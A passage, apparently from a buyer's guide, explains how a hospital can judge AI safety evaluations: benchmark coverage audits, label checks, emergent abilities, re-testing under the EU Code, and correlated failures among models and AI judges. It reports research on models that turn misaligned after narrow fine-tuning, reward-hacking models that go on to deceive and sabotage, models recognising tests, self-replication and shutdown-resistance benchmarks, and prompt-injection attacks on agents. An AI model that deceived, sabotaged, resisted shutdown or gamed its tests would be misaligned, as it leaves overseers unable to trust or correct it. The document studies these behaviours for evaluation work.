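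The percentages depend on how one averages. If *n*ᵢ of the *N*ᵢ questions in benchmark *i* carry a label, the reported figure is

(*n*₁/*N*₁ + *n*₂/*N*₂ + … + *n*₆/*N*₆) / 6,

so the 790 questions in TruthfulQA weigh as much as the 115,700 in MMLU. Pooling all the questions instead gives about 54% for hallucination and 19% for reliability, and moves discriminatory bias into second place with 29%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because a question can have several labels. Prandi and colleagues describe them as shares of the questions relevant to regulation, but their counts reproduce the 61.6% only when divided by all the questions.)

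Most of the questions labeled as hallucination tests come from MMLU, where a wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that this confuses not knowing something with making it up. The tests for hallucination, the most heavily tested risk in the audit, therefore largely measure lack of knowledge.

### What the zeros show

The audit covers only six benchmarks, so it can't show that developers never test whether a model can evade oversight or copy itself. Prandi and colleagues searched the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and listed 23 benchmarks in common use. They kept five and added Humanity's Last Exam. Most of the six measure general knowledge and reasoning, and a test of self-replication would be out of place in an exam on 57 academic subjects.

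The list of 23 also included a biosecurity benchmark, SecureBio, that both OpenAI and Anthropic had used. Prandi and colleagues left it out of their collection without explaining why, so their count of 17 CBRN questions is weak evidence of how much those two companies test for biological risk.

The row for loss of control would have entries if the table used other columns. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks of how AI agents behave, six of which are devoted mainly to autonomy and control. One of the six, RepliBench, has 86 tasks that measure whether an agent can replicate itself, for example by extracting a model's weights and setting up computing power to run them. Others test for covert sabotage and resistance to shutdown. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le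 and colleagues, 2026) groups 19 public benchmarks under the four systemic risks specified in the EU Code, including loss of control, and reports results from running 1,188 items on 18 models. Anthropic tests for automated AI research, another category with a count of zero, under its own framework.

Prandi and colleagues know that companies commission confidential evaluations, but reply that these can't close a gap in public accountability because they aren't part of the public evidence. That position is reasonable, but it supports a narrower finding than people usually take from the audit: in 2025, a company's scores on six popular benchmarks could not have shown that it had assessed loss of control.

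An audit can avoid some of this by counting what people report instead of which benchmarks exist. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It looked for seven kinds of social impact, including bias, privacy and environmental effects. Developers reported little, and their reporting on bias and the environment declined over time. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. But only developers can report authoritatively on some subjects, such as the origin of training data or the labour behind content moderation.

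The hospital should therefore collect tests from outsiders as well as from the vendor. If the vendor mentions a confidential test, the hospital can add a column for it and mark the cells "unseen" until it learns what the items were. Leaving the column out would understate coverage, while relying on the vendor's description to fill it in might overstate it.

### Checking the labels

Few teams can read 194,955 questions by hand, so a language model is a sensible labeller as long as somebody checks it. In *Bench-2-CoP*, a team of five researchers labelled a sample of 597 questions, and Prandi and colleagues compared the model's labels with theirs. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would occur by chance:

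κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two labellers each apply a label to 10% of questions. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. If they agree on 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.72. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Gemini scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, both good by the usual conventions.

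But those figures mostly reflect the common labels. By Gemini's own counts, a sample of 597 questions would contain on average about 0.1 questions on offensive cyber abilities. The researchers probably never saw one, so they couldn't check whether Gemini recognises such questions. Even if they found no questions about evading oversight in their sample, the rule of three would allow for nearly 1,000 in the full collection. Prandi and colleagues argue that the zeros would hold even with a fair amount of labelling error. They are probably right, given what these benchmarks contain, but a high kappa isn't good evidence for it. A better check would be to search the collection for likely words, such as "oversight" or "shut down", and have people read the matches.

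Some of the labels look wrong. Gemini marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a model's tendency to use its abilities harmfully. The sample question Prandi and colleagues print from this benchmark is a puzzle about pushing a boulder to a goal. Gemini also gave the hallucination label to exactly 1,852 questions and the reliability label to 1,855, which suggests that it applied the three labels together. Prandi and colleagues instead take the harmful-use count as a sign that the benchmark gives harmful use a very high priority. Their human check could easily have missed the problem, since only 30 of the 597 sampled questions came from this benchmark.

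The doubtful labels also affect the totals for whole risks. Prandi and colleagues decided which capabilities and propensities contribute to each of the four specified risks, then added up the questions. They count 3,396 questions towards CBRN risk, and 1,857 of those carry the harmful-use label. Harmful manipulation has 88.2% coverage because they count hallucination and bias as components of it. If they counted only the 642 questions labelled for manipulation, persuasion or deception, coverage would be 0.3%. Both percentages are arithmetically correct. The Code doesn't specify which capabilities and propensities contribute to each risk, so whoever draws up the matrix has to decide, and anyone quoting a total needs to know what they decided.

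Emmerson and colleagues handle this step more cautiously. They link each benchmark to a specific harm and each harm to one of the four risks, and keep only the benchmarks they judge to be the clearest evidence. They still say that the links are judgements on which experts may disagree, and that coverage remains uneven.

### What a filled cell is worth

A risk can have tests without having good ones, as the agent benchmarks show. Li and colleagues used ten categories of risk and separated a benchmark's primary subjects, which it is explicitly designed to measure, from secondary ones that some of its test cases happen to touch. Risks from interacting agents were a primary subject of nine of the 40 benchmarks, memory of seven, autonomy and control of six, and privacy of six. Each of the remaining categories except robustness was a primary subject of three to five. Robustness, such as behaving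 consistently when someone rewords a request, was a primary subject of none, though seven touched on it. A matrix that ignored the distinction would show robustness as well covered as memory.

All nine multi-agent benchmarks run in sandboxes, meaning isolated test environments, and give the agents only a fixed set of tools. Six measure safety but not whether the agents still do useful work, so an agent that refused everything could score well. None tests how one agent's error spreads through a group in a real deployment. Of all 40 benchmarks, 34 use sandboxes, four run real tools inside isolated containers, one has a language model imitate the tools, and one uses live systems.

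Li and colleagues suspect that agents look safer in less realistic tests. They cite a benchmark with real tools that found unsafe behaviour in 50–86% of its risky tasks, compared with a failure rate of 23.9% in the benchmark with imitated tools. Their suspicion is plausible, but the two benchmarks used different tasks and models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of realism.

They also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and compared the resulting safety rankings. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.10, no better than chance. Some disagreement is expected because the four benchmarks cover three different risks. The disagreement between AgentDojo and InjecAgent is more worrying, because both test for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Every attack in AgentDojo succeeded against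 GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while none in InjecAgent did.

Results that extreme are a reason to check the transcripts. Li and colleagues believe the AgentDojo failures are genuine because models ranked similarly across most of its simulated workplaces, but a fault in the benchmark's shared set-up could produce the same pattern. InjecAgent may have become too easy, since ten of the 12 models scored zero on it. So many ties also make it hard for any other ranking to agree with it. Whatever the explanation, either benchmark would have filled the prompt-injection cell, and a buyer's conclusion would have depended on which one the vendor chose.

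A test can also end up in the wrong cell when developers reuse it for another purpose. According to Rauh and colleagues, the Winogender and Winobias benchmarks began as tests of whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers later used them to measure social bias in general, although they cover only links between gender and occupation. Of the 95 evaluations that Rauh and colleagues found for toxic content and unfair representation, 23% measured bias through gender and occupation. Religion, disability and age got far less attention, which the total number of evaluations would not have shown.

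Results also depend on how testers combine the scores within a cell. Emmerson and colleagues gave models each item in four altered forms and in one simulated workplace scenario. A model that responds safely to four of the five versions averages 80% on that item, but its worst-case score is zero. When they counted only the worst version of each item, models' scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Some of that drop is arithmetic, since the lowest of several scores can never exceed their average. The rewriting may also have contributed, because a human checker judged that only 83% of sampled alterations still tested the original harm. Even so, someone who needs a model to stay safe when users rephrase their requests should ask for both the average and worst-case scores.

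### Risks with no row

*Bench-2-CoP* has no row for correlated failure or for concentration of power among people, because the EU Code's list of capabilities and propensities includes neither. The audit therefore doesn't report zero coverage for them, so a reader who scans it for zeros won't notice the gap. The ten categories for agents and the four in the Systemic Risk Index, the dashboard that Emmerson and colleagues built, also include neither risk.

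Sometimes the omission is deliberate. The taxonomy that Reuel and colleagues used lists inequality and the concentration of authority among effects on people and society. They left out that whole group because such effects depend on how people deploy a model, and a developer often can't assess them in advance. That boundary is sensible for a study of what developers report about their models, but it means the study has no data on whether anyone evaluates concentration of power.

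Benchmarks have the same limitation, since somebody has to think of a risk before writing questions about it. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and classified them by whether the risk was already known and understood. They found that 170 (81%) test only for predefined, known risks. Another 33 look for new forms of risks that people already anticipate, for instance by automatically generating new attacks. Five examine problems familiar elsewhere in machine learning that safety testers tend to overlook, and two search for behaviour nobody had predicted.

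The 81% partly reflects how Yu and colleagues searched. They looked for papers that contained the word "benchmark", which would often have excluded red-team exercises and studies of real use, where surprises are more likely to turn up. They also stopped adding papers once new ones no longer showed new patterns, which works well for finding the range of practices but poorly for estimating percentages. They ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative.

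They also found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) state which risks they cover, so a buyer will often have to read the items to label a column of the matrix. In 79%, the main or only result is a pass-or-fail rate, and just 36 benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harm. A pass-or-fail test that doesn't make this distinction could count a slightly rude reply and a dangerous dose as one failure each. The hospital can correct for some of this by reading the failures itself.

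The hospital is less likely to miss a row if it combines the scheme's list with its own complaints and incident records, and asks people who will use the assistant what they fear. It should also leave a row for findings that fit nowhere else. For example, if clinicians notice that patients have stopped phoning the ward because the assistant answers so quickly, the hospital should record that in the matrix even though no test measured it.

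## Checking for abilities that appear after testing

The hospital's matrix describes one version of a model, tested with particular tools on particular dates. A year later, the assistant may be able to do things it couldn't do in any of those tests. Its maker may have kept training it, the vendor may have trained it further on its own data, or users may have found better tools or given it more time to compute.

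### How a tested model gains abilities

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and testers can start on a checkpoint before training ends. The model that goes on sale has then had more training than the copy they tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, warns that such tests give limited assurance about the final model, because some abilities appear after a small increase in size or training time. Predictions about larger models based on trends in smaller ones have the same weakness.

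After release, users can get more out of a model without changing it. They can let it reason at length before it answers, connect it to a program that runs code, or find a better prompt. A test score is therefore only a lower bound on ability. The gains can be large. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked them to look up words and keep a running total. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, couldn't complete even four steps. R1, a version of it that reasons before answering, completed more than 100. R1 also had extra training, so the improvement didn't come from computing time alone.

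Results from a small model can also mislead testers about a larger one. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reported that asking a model to write out its intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more. A tester who tried the technique on a small model would have seen no benefit and might not have tried it on a large one.

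Finally, a company that buys access to a model can often fine-tune it, meaning train it further on its own examples. The hospital's vendor might fine-tune the assistant on several thousand old replies so that it sounds like the ward's nurses. Fine-tuning can add skills, and it sometimes changes a model's behaviour on subjects the examples didn't cover.

### The argument over sudden jumps

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In one of their examples, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar improvement only at 68 billion parameters.

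Another of their examples, a test called Word in Context, shows how experts can misread a model's failure. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single worked example, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a much larger model of the same general design, and it beat chance, which showed that GPT-3 had been too small.

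A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task needs *n* steps, the model gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing the task is then *pⁿ*. For a task of 30 steps:

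| Accuracy per step | Chance of finishing the task | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 6 |
| 0.90 | 4% | 3 |
| 0.95 | 21% | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 74% | 0.3 |

The model's success rate jumps from almost zero to 74% when only finished tasks are scored, but counting wrong steps shows steady improvement. A small test exaggerates the jump, because a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.80 would fail every task in a set of 100 nearly nine times in ten.

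Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family. When they scored arithmetic answers by how many characters needed correcting, instead of as right or wrong, the jump became a smooth curve. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also reviewed the emergent abilities that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, and found that over 92% appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

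Wei and colleagues had already accepted that strict scoring could disguise gradual progress, but they thought this an incomplete explanation because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no chain of steps to get wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues had a decent answer. Multiple-choice grading is also all-or-nothing, since the score flips from 0 to 1 when the model starts giving the right option the highest probability. When they scored LaMDA on the probability it gave to each option, its jumps on those tasks disappeared.

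Work since 2025 has revived the idea that some jumps in ability are real. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add long numbers. They repeated the training hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting point and the order of its data. They then tested the models on numbers longer than those in training. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly couldn't. The split remained when they used a continuous score, so strict scoring can't be the whole cause. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size could easily have seen a sudden jump.

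This matters because developers rarely train a large model more than once. If 20% of training runs at some size would produce a model with an ability, a developer who trains only one model of that size has an 80% chance of missing it.

The point in training at which an ability appears also depends partly on chance. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied public checkpoints of small Pythia models, with ten random seeds at each of five sizes. On a task that required a model to continue a repeated pattern, the probability of the right answer stayed tiny and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The jump came at a different point for each seed and earlier on average in larger models, but it never happened in some of the smallest. The researchers brought out most of the gain early by copying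 a few attention patterns (which determine the earlier words that a model draws on) from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it.

Scoring explains many of the jumps reported in 2022, but some abilities seem to appear abruptly, at least in small models. It is hard to establish whether the largest models behave the same way, because nobody can afford to train one eighty times.

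### Why better scoring doesn't remove the risk

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, raises the question of whether an ability should count as emergent if it looks sudden under one score and smooth under another. For safety, the answer depends on the harm. An attacker who needs 30 steps to work gets little from a model that completes 25 of them, so the right score is the strict one, which counts only full success and is the one that jumps. For a harm that takes a single bad reply, such as a leaked patient record, the smooth score measures the danger better.

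A jump in a model's ability to finish a whole task is hard to predict even when its accuracy on each step improves smoothly. Suppose a developer estimates that next year's model will get 97% of steps right, give or take two percentage points. The model's chance of finishing a 30-step task could then be anywhere from 21% to 74%. The developer also has to know what the steps are and have measured earlier models on them, which is impossible for a task that nobody thought of testing.

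Sinha and colleagues turn the same arithmetic round to ask how long a task a model can finish. If *pᴴ* = *s*, where *s* is the success rate that someone requires, then

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 95% accuracy per step, the length rises to about 14 steps, at 99% to about 69, and at 99.9% to about 693. The last improvement would add less than one percentage point to the score on a benchmark of single steps, but it makes the tasks within reach ten times as long. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy tends to fall as a task goes on, and models sometimes catch their own mistakes, so the figures are more useful for intuition than for prediction.

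### Behaviour that nobody trained for

A model can also develop harmful behavior after testing. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to code, these models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions.

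Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Training on the same insecure code mostly didn't produce it either when the requests presented the code as teaching material for a security course. The flawed code therefore can't be the whole cause, because changing its apparent purpose made so much difference.

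The cause is still disputed, but one explanation is that a model treats its training examples as evidence about what sort of author it is imitating, and an author who is reckless about code is probably reckless about other things. Nadaf's work gives this some support. In a model with 14 billion parameters, Nadaf identified the internal activity that separates a reckless speaker from a careful one, then blocked it throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking random activity of the same kind changed nothing. The blocking also stopped the model from learning what the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so it isn't a usable fix yet. The second control failed in this model, where the versions trained on "educational" code gave misaligned answers slightly more often (4.5–8.0%) than those trained on plain insecure code (1.8–5.2%).

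The hospital has more reason to worry about bad advice than bad code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect after training GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, and a person checking the vendor's training data would miss the subtle errors.

How often this happens varies widely. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B went from no misaligned answers to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a rate above 40% for a much smaller model, OLMo 3 7B, after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. But *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed ordinary conversations into similar training data, and only one of its six models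 showed a significant effect, at 18%. A vendor who does the same might avoid most of the problem.

Ranking models by these percentages would be a mistake. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the rate shifted substantially when researchers scored the same answers with a different judge or cut-off. A single rate can also mix misalignment with a general loss of ability, and it doesn't show what kind of bad behaviour the model has picked up.

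A developer's own training can have a similar effect. *Natural Emergent Misalignment*, a web page about an Anthropic study, describes how researchers taught a model ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real coding exercises from the development of Claude Sonnet 3.7 in which those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that the exercises hadn't rewarded, including deception and sabotage, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Because the researchers had planted the knowledge of the cheats, the study shows what can happen in ordinary training, but not how often.

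The hospital can check for this cheaply. The vendor should ask the model the same wide range of questions before and after any fine-tuning, most of them unrelated to the training data. By the rule of three, getting no misaligned answers to 50 different questions would still be consistent with a misalignment rate of up to about 6%.

Such checks become weaker evidence as models get better at recognising tests, so a test that worked on last year's model may not work on a newer one. The EU Code lists a model's ability to recognise that it is being evaluated among the possible sources of systemic risk. A careful test report describes how the testers looked for signs that the model had recognised the test. The hospital can also compare the test results with a sample of what the assistant writes to real patients.

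### What a good report contains

The effort put into elicitation deserves the closest look, because weak testing almost guarantees surprises later. Samwald and colleagues set a useful minimum in the Code. Testers must bring out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, and must give it the kinds of tools it will have in actual use. A report should therefore specify the prompts, tools and computing time, and whether anyone fine-tuned the model to bring out more. Plotting scores against computing time also helps, because a curve that is still rising at its last point shows that the testers stopped too soon.

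The Code requires a safety margin below each threshold that allows for weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and later improvements. It gives no figure, so a reader has to judge whether the margin is wide enough, and a margin can easily look wider than it is. In the 30-step example, a model that finishes 21% of the tasks would reach a threshold of 50% if its accuracy per step rose from 0.95 to 0.977.

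Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. Such an estimate is worth little without a record of earlier ones, so readers need to see the developer's old forecasts and count how often they came true. About nine in ten of the ranges a developer considers 90% likely should contain the actual outcome.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, gives an example of a proper record. Howe trained small language models on artificial languages and predicted when each would learn to continue a repeated sequence, based on a simpler internal mechanism that forms first. After fixing the prediction rule, Howe applied it once to new models. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all 10 runs with a changed model and training text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different language.

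Howe also found that a rule based on the model's overall training error ranked the runs as accurately as the warning sign did, but gave a median of 50 training steps' notice instead of 975. A forecast can therefore be accurate but come too late to act on. Howe then tested the warning sign on a language designed to make it fail, and it gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which the ability couldn't form. Adding a second signal eliminated these false alarms. The method works only when someone already knows which mechanism comes first, which probably excludes most of the abilities that safety testers worry about.

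In open-ended testing, people explore a model without a fixed set of tasks to look for abilities that nobody has listed. The Code requires some of this testing but doesn't specify how much. The hospital can ask who did the testing, how long they spent, and what surprised them. If nothing surprised them, the model may be very predictable, or the testing may have been brief.

### When to test again

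Under the Code, signatories choose when to run lighter evaluations, for instance after a set amount of time or training, or when a model gets more users, tools or computing time. These evaluations can be automated and needn't meet the Code's full standard of rigour, but worrying results should lead to a deeper assessment.

A company must update its Model Report if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Samwald and colleagues' examples of such reasons include further training, new tools, more computing time, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident and better test methods. If the company changes the model on purpose, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless it is about to release a better model or the model's abilities,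 tendencies and tools haven't changed. A company probably can't be confident that abilities haven't changed without testing for them.

These promises bind the model's maker. The vendor, which adds its own instructions and patient records, may have made no such promise, so the hospital should put triggers for retesting in its contract with the vendor. Sensible triggers are a new model version, any fine-tuning, a new tool or data source, more reasoning time and a serious error, plus a fixed date in case none of these occurs.

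### The exemption for similar models

The Code relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. For a risk where the exemption applies, the company doesn't have to use independent evaluators before release or give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If the exemption applies to every identified risk, the company doesn't have to provide the six-monthly updates either. It must still assess the model itself and justify the exemption to the AI Office.

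To qualify, a model has to meet three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. And the models must have no known differences in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to make the risk materially worse.

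The idea is reasonable because companies release many small variants, such as a cheaper version of an existing model, and a full outside evaluation of each would take up the time of already scarce evaluators. The benchmarks are also only one of the three conditions, and the company must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and anything it doesn't know about the older model.

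Still, lightweight benchmarks are poor at detecting the changes that matter here, because they soon become too easy. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported early in 2025 that an OpenAI model was close to expert level by September 2024 on one task in Lab-Bench, a biology benchmark released that July. Suppose an older model gets 98% of single steps right and a new one gets 99%. On a benchmark of 500 questions, that is a difference of about five answers, which could easily be chance. On 30-step tasks where every step must be right, the older model would succeed 55% of the time and the new one 74%.

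A benchmark of abilities could also miss a change in behaviour like the one Betley and colleagues found. The third condition is meant to catch such changes, but it covers only *known* differences, and a company that has done little testing knows of few.

Small increases might also add up. A model that used the exemption can apparently serve as the reference for the next one if it went through the company's own full assessment and the AI Office has its Model Report. The appendix doesn't limit how long this chain can get, although the company must have no other reasonable grounds to think the risks are unacceptable. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or meet the duties it had skipped.

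The hospital should ask whether the model's maker used the exemption, for which risks, and with which older model as the reference. The choice of reference model matters because the Code also accepts models that were on the market before its publication in July 2025, and those may never have gone through its assessment.

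## Checking whether different models fail alike

One row of the hospital's matrix is still empty because nobody has checked whether the model that drafts replies and the model that checks them miss the same errors. The vendor could add checking models from other companies, but that helps only if they make different mistakes. Models from different companies *converge* when they give similar answers and get the same things wrong. This is dangerous when they agree on a wrong answer, because neither model then flags the error.

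### What a common cause does to three checkers

Suppose three checking models each miss 5% of faulty replies. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same fault is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or 0.0125%. Now suppose a fifth of each model's misses have a common cause, such as an outdated dosage table that all three learned from. All three then miss 0.2 × 5% = 1% of faults together, and their remaining misses coincide so rarely that they hardly change the total. If the assistant drafts 20,000 faulty replies a year, two or three reach patients in the first case and about 200 in the second.

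Each checker misses 5% of faults in both cases, so testing them one at a time would give identical results. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure that does show the difference. It divides the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate their separate failure rates predict:

*H* = P(all *k* systems fail) / (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *fₖ*)

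A value of 1 means joint failures are as common as expected by chance. For the three checkers with a common cause, *H* is about 80. For a single system, *H* is always 1, however badly it performs.

Comparing models two at a time also isn't enough to show whether a fault gets past all of them. Suppose checkers A, B and C are tested on four faults. In one case, all three miss the first fault, and each also misses a different one of the remaining three. In another case, all three catch the first fault, and each pair misses a different one of the remaining three. Each checker misses two faults in both cases, and each pair has exactly one miss in common, so every pairwise statistic is the same. But a fault gets past all three checkers only in the first case.

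In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proved that pairwise correlations can't determine how often every model in a group fails at once. On 330 competition mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17, or 5.2%, while the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Seventeen is a small number, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a universal failure. But if the key is right, no vote among the 67 models could have produced a correct answer to any of the 17.

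### Where the likeness comes from

The concern began with simpler algorithms. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, it can do harm even without a shock that makes the algorithm fail for all of them at once. People had usually worried about such a shock, comparing it to a disease that wipes out a crop planted in a single variety.

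In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can use its own assessors or a slightly more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the next name on a list that the first has already used, with all the list's errors. If it used its own assessors, it would get a fresh opinion. Under fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms rationally choose the algorithm and yet hire worse people, on average, than if neither had. (A sufficiently accurate algorithm would still leave both better off.)

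Bommasani and colleagues extended the idea to systems that are merely similar because they share components. They studied *outcome homogenisation*, in which the same person gets a bad result from every decision-maker, as when every employer's software rejects the same job applicant. On three datasets, systems that shared training data failed the same individuals more often. Sharing a base model, which developers adapt to different tasks, had mixed effects depending on how they adapted it.

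Today's language models may become alike for many reasons. Companies train them on much of the same public text with similar methods, and sometimes on the output of other companies' models. Several products may also be adaptations of one base model, which is more likely in a market with few suppliers. Many companies keep their training data secret, so it is hard to determine how much each cause contributes.

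### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study, used models' published answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong answer. The average was 60% among 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

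Pairs from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more, but so did pairs of accurate models with no such connection. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

The chance figures probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. They are calculated as if all wrong options were equally tempting, but exam writers include some that are meant to tempt, and students would also cluster on those. Tempting options can't easily explain why models from the same company agree more than models from different companies.

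Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of agreement beyond chance that takes accuracy into account. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but the agreement expected by chance, *c*ₑ, is that of two independent models with the same accuracies, *a*₁ and *a*₂. On questions with *m* options,

*c*ₑ = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*m* − 1).

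The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both happen on the same wrong option. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate on four-option questions would agree about 81% of the time, so 81% agreement is no sign of convergence. If they agree on 90% of questions, the measure comes to about 0.46. (The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, which also captures how confident it is.)

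Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so the difficulty of the questions that accurate models still get wrong doesn't seem to be the main explanation.

A high correlation between models' errors can mislead without a proper comparison. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini across 568 questions, and contrasts this with 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. But the human range comes from earlier research, not from people answering those 568 questions. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so a question set with more surprising outcomes would raise the correlation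 for people too.

The type of agreement that matters also depends on how the models are used. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates how often two models are both wrong from how often they then give the same wrong answer. The hospital's checkers only pass or flag a reply, so the first figure is enough. If several models voted on a diagnosis, the second would matter as well, because wrong answers are easier to outvote when they differ from each other.

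### When models grade other models

Many safety tests use AI models as judges, and a judge that would make the same mistake as the model it grades will mark that mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges also underrated more accurate models, since a judge can't identify a right answer to a question it would get wrong.

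Using a judge from another company reduces this bias only if the two models make different mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

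A panel of judges is a common remedy. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes in the panel as

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case, and the panel was barely more accurate than its best member.

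Some of those 51 answers may be defensible, because Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But even when all nine judges agreed, they matched the human majority only 91% of the time, so a unanimous panel is weaker evidence than it seems.

Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of AI judge made correlated errors. The data couldn't show whether this came from shared training, unclear marking rules or disagreement among the human raters.

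### Similar answers to open questions

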